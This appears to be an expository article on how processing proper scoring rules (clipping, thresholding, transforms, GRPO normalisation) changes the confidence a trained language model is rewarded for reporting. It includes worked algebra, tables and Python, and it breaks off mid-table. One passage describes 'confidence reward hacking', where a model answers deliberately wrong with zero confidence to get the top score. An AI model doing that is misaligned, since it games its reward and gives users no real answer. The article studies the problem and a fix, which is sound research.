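# How clipping, thresholding, normalizing and selecting on a proper scoring rule change what a learner is rewarded for reporting

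## What is a proper scoring rule, and how does it become a reward?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It converts the probability a forecaster gave an event, and whether the event happened, into a number. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to rank their users, and researchers use them as rewards to train language models to state how sure they are.

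A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. This guarantee applies to the unmodified score, which is seldom what reinforcement learning uses to make a model's better-rewarded outputs more frequent. Engineers clip the score, convert it to pass or fail, add it to other rewards, divide it by the spread of a group of scores, or use it only to select the highest-scoring output. Some of these changes keep honest reporting optimal, but others reward exaggeration or hedging.

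*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces proper scoring rules to Brier, who in 1950 proposed a quadratic score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. Good's logarithmic score followed in 1952. McCarthy stated the general concept in 1956, and Savage made it a foundation for subjective probability in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extended the theory to general outcome spaces. Later work usually cites the journal version, Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

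### Three scores and one belief

The belief, p, is the probability that the forecaster's information best supports. The report, q, is the probability she states. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(q, y) is then a reward, and higher is better. (Much of the literature writes the same rules as losses to minimize; only the sign differs.) The forecaster does not know y when she reports, so she can only aim at the expected score:

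E(q) = p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report gives a higher E than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower E. It is weakly proper if it is proper but not strictly so, meaning that for some belief, another report does as well as the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery's example is the zero-one score, which is 1 when the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens. If her belief is 0.7, every report above one half has an expected score of 0.7, so an optimal report reveals only which side of one half her belief is on. A reward that ignores the report is also weakly proper.

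Three scores recur in what follows:

- Log score: S(q, 1) = ln q and S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q)
- Brier score: S(q, y) = −(y − q)²
- Linear score: S(q, 1) = q and S(q, 0) = 1 − q

The log and Brier scores are strictly proper. The Brier score stays between −1 and 0, while the log score falls without limit as the probability reported for what happened approaches zero. The linear score is improper, although it looks like the most natural of the three because it is just the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

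If a learner believes an event has probability 0.7, an honest report under the Brier score loses 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, so its expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. A report of 1 loses nothing if the event happens and a full point if it does not, so its expected score is lower, at −0.30. Under the linear score, the honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and a report of 1 has a higher expected score of 0.70.

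| Report q (belief 0.7) | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The Brier and log columns peak at 0.7. The linear column keeps rising because its expected score, (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, is a straight line in q. The line slopes upward for any belief above one half, even 0.51, so the best report is 1. The expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², where p(1 − p) is the loss from uncertainty, which even an honest forecaster incurs, and (q − p)² is the additional loss from misreporting.

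### The slope condition

Suppose the forecaster raises her report slightly. If the event happens, her score changes at the rate S'(q, 1), where the prime marks the derivative with respect to the report; under any sensible rule this is a gain. If the event does not happen, her score changes at the rate S'(q, 0), a loss. She does not know which will apply, so she weighs the upward pull by p and the downward pull by 1 − p. Under a proper rule the expected score peaks at the belief, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak. Hence, for every p strictly between 0 and 1,

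p S'(p, 1) + (1 − p) S'(p, 0) = 0

When the report equals the belief, the slopes of a proper score for the two outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability, sum to zero. For the Brier score, the slopes are S'(q, 1) = 2(1 − q) and S'(q, 0) = −2q, so at a belief and report of 0.7 the weighted slopes are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × (−1.4) = −0.42. For the log score, the slopes are 1/q and −1/(1 − q), and the weighted slopes are 1 and −1. The linear score has slopes of 1 and −1 at every report, so for a forecaster with belief 0.7 the net weighted slope is always 0.4, and the expected score is highest at a report of 1.

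*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) gives the condition in this form, for losses. Flatness alone does not settle the matter, since a curve is also flat at the bottom of a valley. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, present the full version, which they credit to Shuford and colleagues. Translated into rewards, a differentiable rule is proper exactly when one nonnegative weight function w governs both slopes: S'(q, 1) = (1 − q) w(q) and S'(q, 0) = −q w(q). Substituting these into the derivative of the expected score gives

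E'(q) = (p − q) w(q)

so the net pull points upward from any report below the belief and downward from any report above it. For the Brier score w is 2 everywhere; for the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows very large near 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.99 feels a downward slope of 0.58 under the Brier score and of about 29 under the log score.

For a given belief, the report that maximizes expected reward depends on the ratio of the reward's slopes under the two outcomes. A processing step that makes the reward steeper for only one outcome moves that report away from the belief, even though the original rule was proper.

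### From a score to a training signal

Researchers have scored the probabilities that language models state in text in two kinds of task. In the first, the model predicts an event outside itself. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, for the percentage chance that perturbing a given gene has a strong effect on a cell, and rewarded it with the log score against the laboratory result. In the second, the model states its confidence in its own answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the log score for this task. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score and added 1 for a correct answer.

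Once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that the answer is right is either 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about whether the answer is right. This is why the definition of belief refers to the information the forecaster has.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write such a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Their condition for honest confidence is the same slope condition. They also show that a model restricted to whole percentages loses little, because under mild assumptions its best report is one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability.

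Training changes the reported probability q indirectly, by shifting the model's probability distribution over possible responses, some of which contain "60%" and some "90%". *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the common algorithms to four steps: pick a question, sample several responses, compute a weight for each, and adjust the model's parameters so that each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to its weight. This is a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model's distribution over responses. If the weight is the reward itself, the method is REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), and the average adjustment is in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

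Using raw rewards as weights makes the updates noisy. Brier scores are never positive, so raw weights would make nearly every sampled response less likely, and good responses would gain only because bad ones lost more. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model typically gets on that question, and call the result the response's advantage. Training then makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored.

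Some algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to predict the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the critic is typically as large as the model being trained. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead estimates the baseline from the scores of a group of responses that the model gives to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per question because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The group mean also includes the score of the response being compared with it. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that this multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G for a group of size G, which makes the expected update smaller without changing its direction.

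A small group shows properness at work. Suppose the belief is 0.7 and three responses state 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, their Brier scores are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.117. If it does not, the scores are −0.25, −0.49 and −0.81, with a mean of −0.517. Subtracting the means, and then averaging with weights 0.7 and 0.3, gives:

| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
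|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

The honest report never has the highest score in its group, because 0.9 scores higher when the event happens and 0.5 scores higher when it doesn't. Yet it is the only report that training makes more likely on average. This result depends on the sizes of the advantages as well as their order, and the sizes for the two outcomes must stay in proportion to each other.

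### The reward as written and the quantity the update increases

A training run may increase something other than the reward function in its code, because the weights in the update depend on how the reward is processed afterwards. Davis and Recht worked out what is increased when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Plain REINFORCE increases the probability of a right answer. Training only on correct samples increases something close to the logarithm of that probability, and GRPO increases something close to the arcsine of its square root. All of these rise and fall together, so for a single question the best possible model is the same.

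That reassurance does not apply to stated probabilities, because they can take many values, the outcome may be random, and a distortion can favour one report over another. Bereket and Leskovec used the log score as the written reward in all their runs, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation was enough to make calibrated reports badly overconfident.

*SanSi* (2026) describes a model that spreads probability over a set of options and samples one. Its reward is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise, minus the probability it gave that option. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the model's belief in A is 0.7 but it puts probability q on A. The average reward as written is q(0.7 − q) + (1 − q)(0.3 − (1 − q)), or 2.4q − 2q² − 0.7, which peaks at q = 0.6. Taken at face value, this reward favors hedging, since the best report gives A less probability than the model's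 belief does.

The update instead treats each reward as a fixed number and shifts probability toward the option that earns more. Option A earns 0.7 − q on average and option B earns q − 0.7. The update therefore favors A when q is below 0.7 and B when q is above it, so q settles at 0.7. *SanSi* proves that, in general, the expected update follows half the Brier score. In all three repetitions of its experiments, models trained this way were also somewhat better calibrated than models trained with a supervised loss.

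The quantity that the update increases must therefore be proper after all the processing. A proper formula in the code does not guarantee this, and *SanSi* shows that it is not strictly necessary either.

### What properness does not give

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting, but an honest forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who knows nothing else and honestly reports 0.5 every morning has an average Brier score of −0.25. A colleague with radar, who can tell days with a 90% chance of rain from days with a 10% chance and reports those probabilities, averages −0.09. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of forecasts sharpness, and note that forecasts drawn from the long-run climate record are calibrated by construction but often lack it.

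Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events that a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts reports into bins, ten of them in the work of both Damani and colleagues and Bereket and Leskovec, and averages the gap between what the reports stated and what happened:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of reports in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

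If a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and 70 are right, and 100 answers with confidence 0.3 and 30 are right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The forecaster who always says 0.5 in the town where it rains on half the days has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't show that a forecast is useful.

A proper scoring rule also doesn't ensure accuracy when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, the maximum, while a sincere attempt with a 0.7 chance of success, reported honestly, has an expected score of −0.21. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise on practical datasets. The reward of Damani and colleagues removes this incentive by adding a point for a correct answer. The sincere attempt then has an expected reward of 0.70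 − 0.21 = 0.49, while the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0. In general, an honestly reported answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

A proper reward guarantees calibration only at the optimum, which training may not reach, especially for questions unlike those in the training set. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. The model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03, against 0.37 for the same model trained on correctness alone. Its average ECE on six other datasets was 0.21. That is much better than the 0.46 of the correctness-trained model and the 0.40 of the untrained one, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is too large to call the model calibrated.

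Strictly proper rules all give the best expected score to a report that matches the model's belief, but they penalize other reports differently. If the belief is 0.7, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04. The expected log score worsens by 0.15 for 0.9 but only 0.08 for 0.5, so under that rule it is better to err towards 0.5 than equally far towards 1. Tan and colleagues built a family of strictly proper rewards that range from lenient to harsh on overconfidence, and the models they trained tended to be more confident under the lenient rewards and more cautious under the harsh ones.

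## Which transforms of a score keep honest reporting optimal?

Multiplying a proper score by a positive number a and adding a constant b keeps honest reporting optimal. The expected score E(q) of a report q becomes aE(q) + b, which peaks at the same report. For example, the Brier score runs from −1 to 0, so an engineer can add 1 to get rewards between 0 and 1, then multiply by ten to make them larger. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, credit this result about positive affine transforms to Toda (1963).

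The added constant can depend on the outcome. If the learner receives aS(q, 1) + b₁ when the event happens and aS(q, 0) + b₀ when it does not, its expected reward is aE(q) + pb₁ + (1 − p)b₀, and the report q appears only in the first term. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only in this way. The point that Damani and colleagues add for a correct answer is a constant of this kind, because the confidence a model reports does not affect whether the answer it has already written is correct.

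Multiplying the score by a factor that depends on the outcome can make honest reporting suboptimal. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1, and an engineer multiplies the score by nine whenever the event happens, to give rare events more weight in training. The incentive to raise the report q is now nine times as strong, while the incentive to lower it is unchanged. Under the Brier score, the two balance when 0.1 × 9 × (1 − q) = 0.9 × q, so the learner does best by reporting q = 0.5 instead of 0.1.

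*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) correctly states that multiplying both payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant to each keeps a scoring rule proper, even if the two constants differ. It later says that a rule also stays proper after a positive affine transformation of only one payoff, but this is true only if the transformation adds a constant without multiplying. The multiplier can differ between questions, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome or the report. It then changes how much each question counts, but not the best report on it.

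### The odds formula

Now let f be any smooth, increasing function, and let the learner receive f(S(q, y)) in place of S(q, y). By the chain rule, the transform multiplies the slope of the score under outcome y by f'(S(q, y)). This factor is the outcome weight. A proper score has slopes (1 − q)w(q) and −q w(q), so the expected transformed reward is flat where

p × f'(S(q, 1)) × (1 − q)w(q) = (1 − p) × f'(S(q, 0)) × q w(q)

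Cancelling w(q) and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [f'(S(q, 1)) / f'(S(q, 0))]

The left side is the odds of the report, which is the reported probability of the event divided by the reported probability against it. A belief of 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The second bracket is the ratio of the two outcome weights. If the ratio is 1, the report matches the belief. If the transform makes the reward twice as steep when the event happens as when it doesn't, the report's odds are twice the belief's, so a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.82.

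Honesty is optimal for every belief if and only if f'(S(p, 1)) = f'(S(p, 0)) for every p between 0 and 1. When these two derivatives share a common value m(q) at each report q, the derivative of the expected reward is (p − q)m(q)w(q), which is positive for reports below the belief p and negative for reports above it. An affine transform meets this condition because its slope is constant.

The report q appears on both sides of the equation, so solving for it can take algebra or a computer. For some transforms the equation has no solution between 0 and 1, and the best report is then 0 or 1.

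### Taking the square root of the loss, and squaring it

The Brier score is −B, where B is the squared error (y − q)². An engineer might take the square root of B to return the error to the scale of probabilities, or square B to punish large errors more heavily. Both changes preserve the order of individual scores, so a smaller error still earns a better reward.

The square root of B is the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. The reward −√B is therefore the linear score plus a constant, and the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 1. In the odds formula, the ratio of outcome weights is q/(1 − q), so the equation becomes q/(1 − q) = 2.33 × q/(1 − q), which no report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies.

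Squaring B has the opposite effect. The transform is f(s) = −s², whose slope at a score of −B is 2B, so the outcome weights are 2(1 − q)² and 2q². The formula becomes

q/(1 − q) = 2.33 × (1 − q)²/q²

and hence (q/(1 − q))³ = 2.33. The cube root of 2.33 is 1.326, and odds of 1.326 correspond to a report of 0.57. A learner that is 70% sure does best by saying 57%.

Both cases have a reward of the form −|error|^k. For k > 1, the same steps give q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(k − 1)).

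| Power k of the absolute error | Best report for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 (square root of B) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 (B itself) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 (B squared) | 0.57 |

The transform's curvature determines the direction of these errors. Under the Brier and log scores, the learner scores higher if the outcome it called more likely happens. A convex transform is steeper at high scores, so it gives more weight to that outcome and rewards overconfidence, moving the best report further from one half. A concave transform is steeper at low scores, so it gives more weight to the other outcome and rewards hedging, moving the best report towards one half. As functions of the Brier score, −√B is convex and −B² is concave.

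Exponentiation is a convex transform, and it turns the log score S = ln q into the linear score, because exp(S) = q. Exponentiating the Brier score distorts the report less. The ratio of outcome weights is then exp(2q − 1), and solving the odds formula numerically for a belief of 0.7 gives a report of about 0.81.

The results above apply to transforms of individual scores. Root mean squared error instead averages the Brier score over a set of forecasts and then takes the square root. With a large set, this is close to computing f(E(q)) rather than the expectation of f(S), and any increasing f leaves the peak of E(q) in place. The distortion comes from transforming scores before averaging them, so when the average is transformed instead, any remaining distortion shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

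### Nonlinear transforms that do no harm

Given these examples, it is tempting to conclude that every nonlinear transform breaks properness. For events with two outcomes, that is false, and the two best-known scoring rules supply the counterexample. Since √B is the distance between report and outcome, 1 − √B is the probability that the learner gave to what happened. Hence

log score = ln(1 − √B)

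The log score is therefore an increasing, nonlinear function of the Brier score, and both are strictly proper. The transform keeps honest reporting optimal because its two outcome weights are equal at every report. Its slope is 1/(2√B(1 − √B)), where √B is 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. Both values of √B give an outcome weight of 1/(2q(1 − q)), which is about 2.38 at a report of 0.7. Multiplying the Brier score's constant weight of 2 by this factor gives 1/(q(1 − q)), the weight function of the log score.

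This transform is concave for Brier scores below −0.25 and convex above. For any report, the score for the outcome it favors is in the convex part, the score for the other outcome is in the concave part, and the transform has the same slope at both scores. A transform of the Brier score that is convex throughout or concave throughout can meet this equal-slope condition for every report only if it is a straight line.

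Infinitely many transforms of this kind keep honest reporting optimal. The transform's slope only has to be positive and have the same value at r as at 1 − r, where r = √B is the absolute error. For example, the slope 6r(1 − r) turns the Brier score into −(4r³ − 3r⁴), which also runs from −1 to 0. If the learner believes and reports 0.7, the slope of this reward with respect to the report is 0.756 if the event happens and −1.764 if it does not. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.529 and −0.529, which cancel as properness requires.

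### Three or more outcomes

The freedom to bend a score disappears when a model must spread probability over three or more options, as it might for a multiple-choice question. The Brier score for several options is minus the sum of squared errors across all of them. If option i turns out to be right,

S_i = −[(1 − q_i)² + the squares of the other reported probabilities]

With three options this runs from −2 to 0. For a transform f to keep honesty optimal, shifting a little probability from one option to another must leave the expected reward flat at the honest report. Let m_i be the slope of f at S_i, and M the average of these slopes weighted by the beliefs p_i. Differentiating the expected reward as probability moves from option j to option i gives

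2[p_i(m_i − M) − p_j(m_j − M)] = 0

So p_i(m_i − M) is the same for all three options. The three values sum to M − M = 0, so each is zero, and every option with nonzero probability under the model must have the same outcome weight.

With two outcomes, many transforms could meet a similar requirement. A Brier score of −0.09 if the event happens always goes with a score of −0.49 if it does not, because both come from a report of 0.7. The transform needs equal slopes at those two values, and other reports impose conditions only on other pairs. With three options, a score on one option no longer determines the score on another. The reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both score −0.5 if the first option is right, but if the second option is right, they score −0.5 and −1.5 respectively.

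A continuous path of reports connects these two. Along it, the score for the first option stays at −0.5 while the score for the second takes every value from −0.5 to −1.5, so f must have the same slope throughout that range. The possible pairs of scores now fill an area instead of the curve they traced with two outcomes. Repeating the argument from other starting scores shows that the slope is constant over the whole range from −2 to 0. This makes f a straight line, so only affine transforms of the Brier score keep honest reporting optimal.

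The log score is still proper with three options, but it is no longer a transform of the Brier score. If the first option is right, the reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.423, 0.289, 0.289) both have a Brier score of −0.5, but their log scores are −0.69 and −0.86.

With three options, applying a nonlinear function f to the log score also stops honest reporting from being optimal. Considering small shifts of probability between two options shows that honest reporting is optimal only if f has the same slope at ln p₁ and ln p₂ whenever p₁ + p₂ < 1. Any two probabilities below 1 can each be paired with the same sufficiently small probability, so the slope must again be constant. A model that only reports confidence in its own answer faces just two outcomes, right and wrong, so it can still be scored with the nonlinear transforms that keep honest reporting optimal.

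### Risk-averse forecasters

Economists faced the same problem when they began paying people by proper scoring rules. Most people prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although both pay $50 on average. Economists model this risk aversion with a concave utility function u, which converts money into its value to the person. A forecaster who receives S dollars maximizes the expectation of u(S), so u transforms the score as f does above. The first-order condition in Armantier and Treich's paper is the odds formula with u in place of f.

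Winkler and Murphy analyzed the effect in 1970 for the quadratic scoring rule, an affine version of the Brier score. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Winkler and Murphy showed that for some utility functions a risk-seeking forecaster reports a sharp distribution and a risk-averse one reports a nearly uniform one. Armantier and Treich proved that risk aversion pulls reports towards one half under every proper rule for two outcomes that gives the same score for either outcome when the report is one half. They also proved that this pull is stronger for more risk-averse forecasters.

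They then ran an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, with 301 current and former university students. Participants considered 30 events based on a roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments calculated from the quadratic rule. In the control group, reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with the switch near a probability of one half, as risk aversion predicts.

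Paying ten times as much made this bias larger. Participants who received a flat fee and only imagined the larger payments were less biased, but their answers were noisier. Risk aversion cannot explain all of the bias. Reports were more biased when participants had to work out a probability from the sum of the dice than when the dice gave a number from 1 to 100, but under expected utility, equal probabilities should have produced equal reports.

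Multiplying a reward by a positive constant keeps honest reporting optimal by itself, but, like higher pay, it can change the best report if a nonlinear transform follows. Suppose the Brier score is multiplied by a before the concave transform f(s) = −exp(−s) is applied. For a belief of 0.7, solving the odds formula numerically gives a best report of about 0.69 when a is 0.1, 0.64 when a is 1 and 0.54 when a is 10. The distortion is smaller for small a because the transform is closer to a straight line over the narrower range of scores. If the transform is a power of the loss, the multiplier doesn't affect the best report, because it only multiplies the transformed loss by another constant.

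Adding a constant that depends on the outcome can also change the optimal report if a nonlinear transform is applied afterward. Armantier and Treich gave some participants a bonus if the event happened. A risk-averse forecaster with such a bonus should report a lower probability, because this moves money to the outcome where she has less. These participants did lower their reports, but by less than the theory predicted.

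The same thing can happen to a language model that earns a Brier score plus a point for a correct answer. The combined reward is at most 1. Suppose the engineer penalizes the square of the shortfall from 1, which is (1 − q)² for a right answer and 1 + q² for a wrong one. The outcome weights are twice these shortfalls, so for a belief of 0.7

q/(1 − q) = 2.33 × (1 − q)²/(1 + q²)

The best report is now about 0.41. Squaring the Brier loss alone lowered it from 0.70 to 0.57, but squaring after adding the bonus lowers it below one half, so a model that is more likely right than wrong would do best by reporting that it is probably wrong.

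Carvalho and colleagues consider it acceptable to assume that computational agents are risk neutral, since such agents are programmable. That is reasonable for an agent that maximizes its expected score, but a programmer who passes the score through a concave function makes the agent act as if it were risk averse, perhaps without intending to.

### Correcting or limiting the distortion

In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (2001), Sonnemans and Offerman proposed correcting people's reports for their attitudes to risk and probability. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), they and their colleagues offered a correction that also covers theories of choice other than expected utility, and showed in an experiment that it was feasible. The researcher first observes what a person reports for events with known probabilities, then inverts that response curve to recover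 her beliefs about other events from her reports.

An engineer has an easier task, because she knows the transform and can solve the odds formula for the belief:

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [f'(S(q, 0)) / f'(S(q, 1))]

If training used the squared Brier loss, cubing the odds of a reported 0.57 recovers the model's belief of 0.70. This works only if training has brought the model to the report that minimizes its expected loss. The belief can't be recovered if training used the square root of the Brier loss, because every belief above one half, whether 0.51 or 0.99, then leads to a report of 1.

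Pessimism can also lead people to report 0.5 when they believe something else. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that a large share of people's reports are exactly 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, that report pays the same whatever happens, while the payment for any other report depends on the outcome. A pessimist may give each outcome less weight when it brings the better payment than when it brings the worse one. Suppose she gives an event a weight of 0.45 when it pays more, leaving 0.55 for its opposite. Raising her report slightly above 0.5 then looks like a loss. If she also gives the opposite outcome a weight of 0.45 when it pays more, lowering her report looks like a loss too. People with quite different beliefs can therefore give the same report.

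A kink in the reward produces the same bunching. Suppose an engineer subtracts −0.25, the score of a 0.5 report, from each Brier score and doubles the result when it is negative. For a report above one half, the result is doubled only if the event does not happen, so reporting above one half improves the expected reward over reporting 0.5 only if the learner believes the event is more than twice as likely to happen as not. By symmetry, the best report is 0.5 for every belief from one third to two thirds. For a belief of 0.7, it is about 0.54.

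Kothiyal and colleagues solved the problem for two outcomes with rules under which one outcome always pays more than the other, and Carvalho and colleagues extended this to any number of outcomes. They add a large enough constant to the payments for each successive outcome that the ranges of payments no longer overlap. No report then guarantees a fixed payment, and each belief leads to a different report. The constants don't change which report is best for a risk-neutral forecaster, as explained at the start of this section.

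Other researchers tried to limit the misreporting in advance. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, shows that if a forecaster's risk aversion is below a known level, a suitable scoring rule can keep her report as close to her belief as the researcher likes. Sandroni and Shmaya describe a scheme that needs no limit on risk aversion, in which the score sets her chance of winning the larger of two prizes.

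Chambers and colleagues also give a formula that shows the pull towards one half. For a forecaster with utility −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more risk aversion, the best report q minimizes V(q) + R(q, p)/α. V(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is q, and R is the relative entropy, which measures how far the report departs from the actual belief p. For the Brier score, V(q) is −q(1 − q), which is lowest at one half, so the first term moves the report towards one half while the second keeps it near the belief. As α shrinks, the second term dominates and the report approaches the actual belief.

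The odds formula also limits how far a smooth transform f can move the best report from the belief. If the slope of f is positive over the whole range of possible scores, and its steepest slope is at most K times its shallowest, then the ratio of outcome weights lies between 1/K and K. The odds of the best report are therefore within a factor K of the odds of the belief. If K is 1.1, a belief of 0.7 leads to a report between 0.68 and 0.72. An engineer who must squash rewards can keep the distortion small by first scaling the scores to fit the nearly straight part of the curve. This limit doesn't hold for a score floor, because the slope is zero below the floor.

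### A numerical check

None of this algebra is necessary to test a particular reward. It is enough to fix a belief, compute the expected transformed reward for every report on a fine grid, and see where it peaks. This short Python program does so for the squared Brier loss:

```python
import numpy as np

q = np.linspace(0.001, 0.999, 999)   # possible reports

def reward(q, y):
    B = (y - q) ** 2                 # squared error
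    return -B ** 2                   # the transform to test

for p in [0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9]:
    expected = p * reward(q, 1) + (1 - p) * reward(q, 0)
    print(p, round(q[expected.argmax()], 3))
```

For the five beliefs, the best reports are 0.325, 0.430, 0.500, 0.570 and 0.675. Replacing the transform with `np.log(1 - np.sqrt(B))` gives back the beliefs themselves. For a belief of 0.7, the expected rewards under the four versions are:

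| Report q | −B | −√B | −B² | ln(1 − √B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.500 | −0.063 | −0.693 |
| 0.57 | −0.227 | −0.472 | −0.056 | −0.647 |
| 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.420 | −0.078 | −0.611 |
| 0.85 | −0.233 | −0.360 | −0.157 | −0.683 |
| 1.00 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −∞ |

The check should include several beliefs away from 0.5. At a belief of 0.5, the squared Brier loss passes because symmetry makes the pulls towards 0 and 1 equal. Plotting the whole curve also helps, since `argmax` returns a single report even when many tie. With −√B and a belief of 0.5, every report has an expected reward of −0.5, and rounding determines which one the program prints.

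## What happens when the score is clipped?

Clipping a reward means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. In the mid-2010s, DeepMind's engineers clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 when they trained agents to play Atari games. This limited the size of the updates and let them use one learning rate for games with very different scoring scales, but the agents could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

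Engineers have a stronger reason to clip the log score, because it has no lower limit. A report of 0 for something that happens scores minus infinity, which would ruin the update. Clipping also sets a finite worst score, so engineers can score an unreadable answer below any valid forecast, or make the bonus for a correct answer large enough to outweigh any loss from the confidence score.

An engineer can clip the score after computing it, or clip the report before scoring it. The two can look almost the same in code, but only clipping the report keeps honest reporting optimal. (Neither is the clipping in Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a response's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that operation.)

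### Floors and clips in current training code

The Brier score stays between −1 and 0, so it doesn't need clipping. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) and *FutureWorld* (2026) both train forecasting models on the plain Brier score and give −1, its lowest value, to an output without a valid probability. The first paper also describes a milder scheme that gives −0.25 instead, the score of a 0.5 report. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is never below −0.25, so even the milder scheme doesn't reward a model for leaving out the probability.

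The log score has no lower bound, so it needs a limit. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five strictly proper scores in separate runs. They clipped every reported probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9, still better than the −8 they gave unreadable answers. They note that clipping penalizes overconfidence near zero less than the full log score would. For example, a report of 0.0001 for an event that happens scores −6.9 instead of −9.2.

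In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search news archives and forecast events. Their main runs used the Brier score. In a comparison using the log score, they replaced the probability of the actual outcome with 0.001 whenever it was lower, which set a minimum score without changing the reported forecast. They also tested BLF, an existing forecasting method, and clipped its yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.05 and 0.95. This clipping changed the forecasts but created no incentive, because BLF does not train the model.

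### A floor under the log score

Suppose an engineer raises every log score below ln 0.05, or about −2.996, to that value. A learner who believes an event has probability 0.9 and reports honestly scores ln 0.9 if the event happens and ln 0.1 if it does not. The floor affects neither score, so the expected score is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325. A report of 1 scores 0 if the event happens and −2.996 if it does not, for an expected score of −0.300, so the learner does better by claiming certainty.

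| Report q (belief 0.9) | Log score, unclipped | Score floored at ln 0.05 | Report clipped to 0.05–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.362 | −0.362 | −0.362 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| 0.95 | −0.346 | −0.346 | −0.346 |
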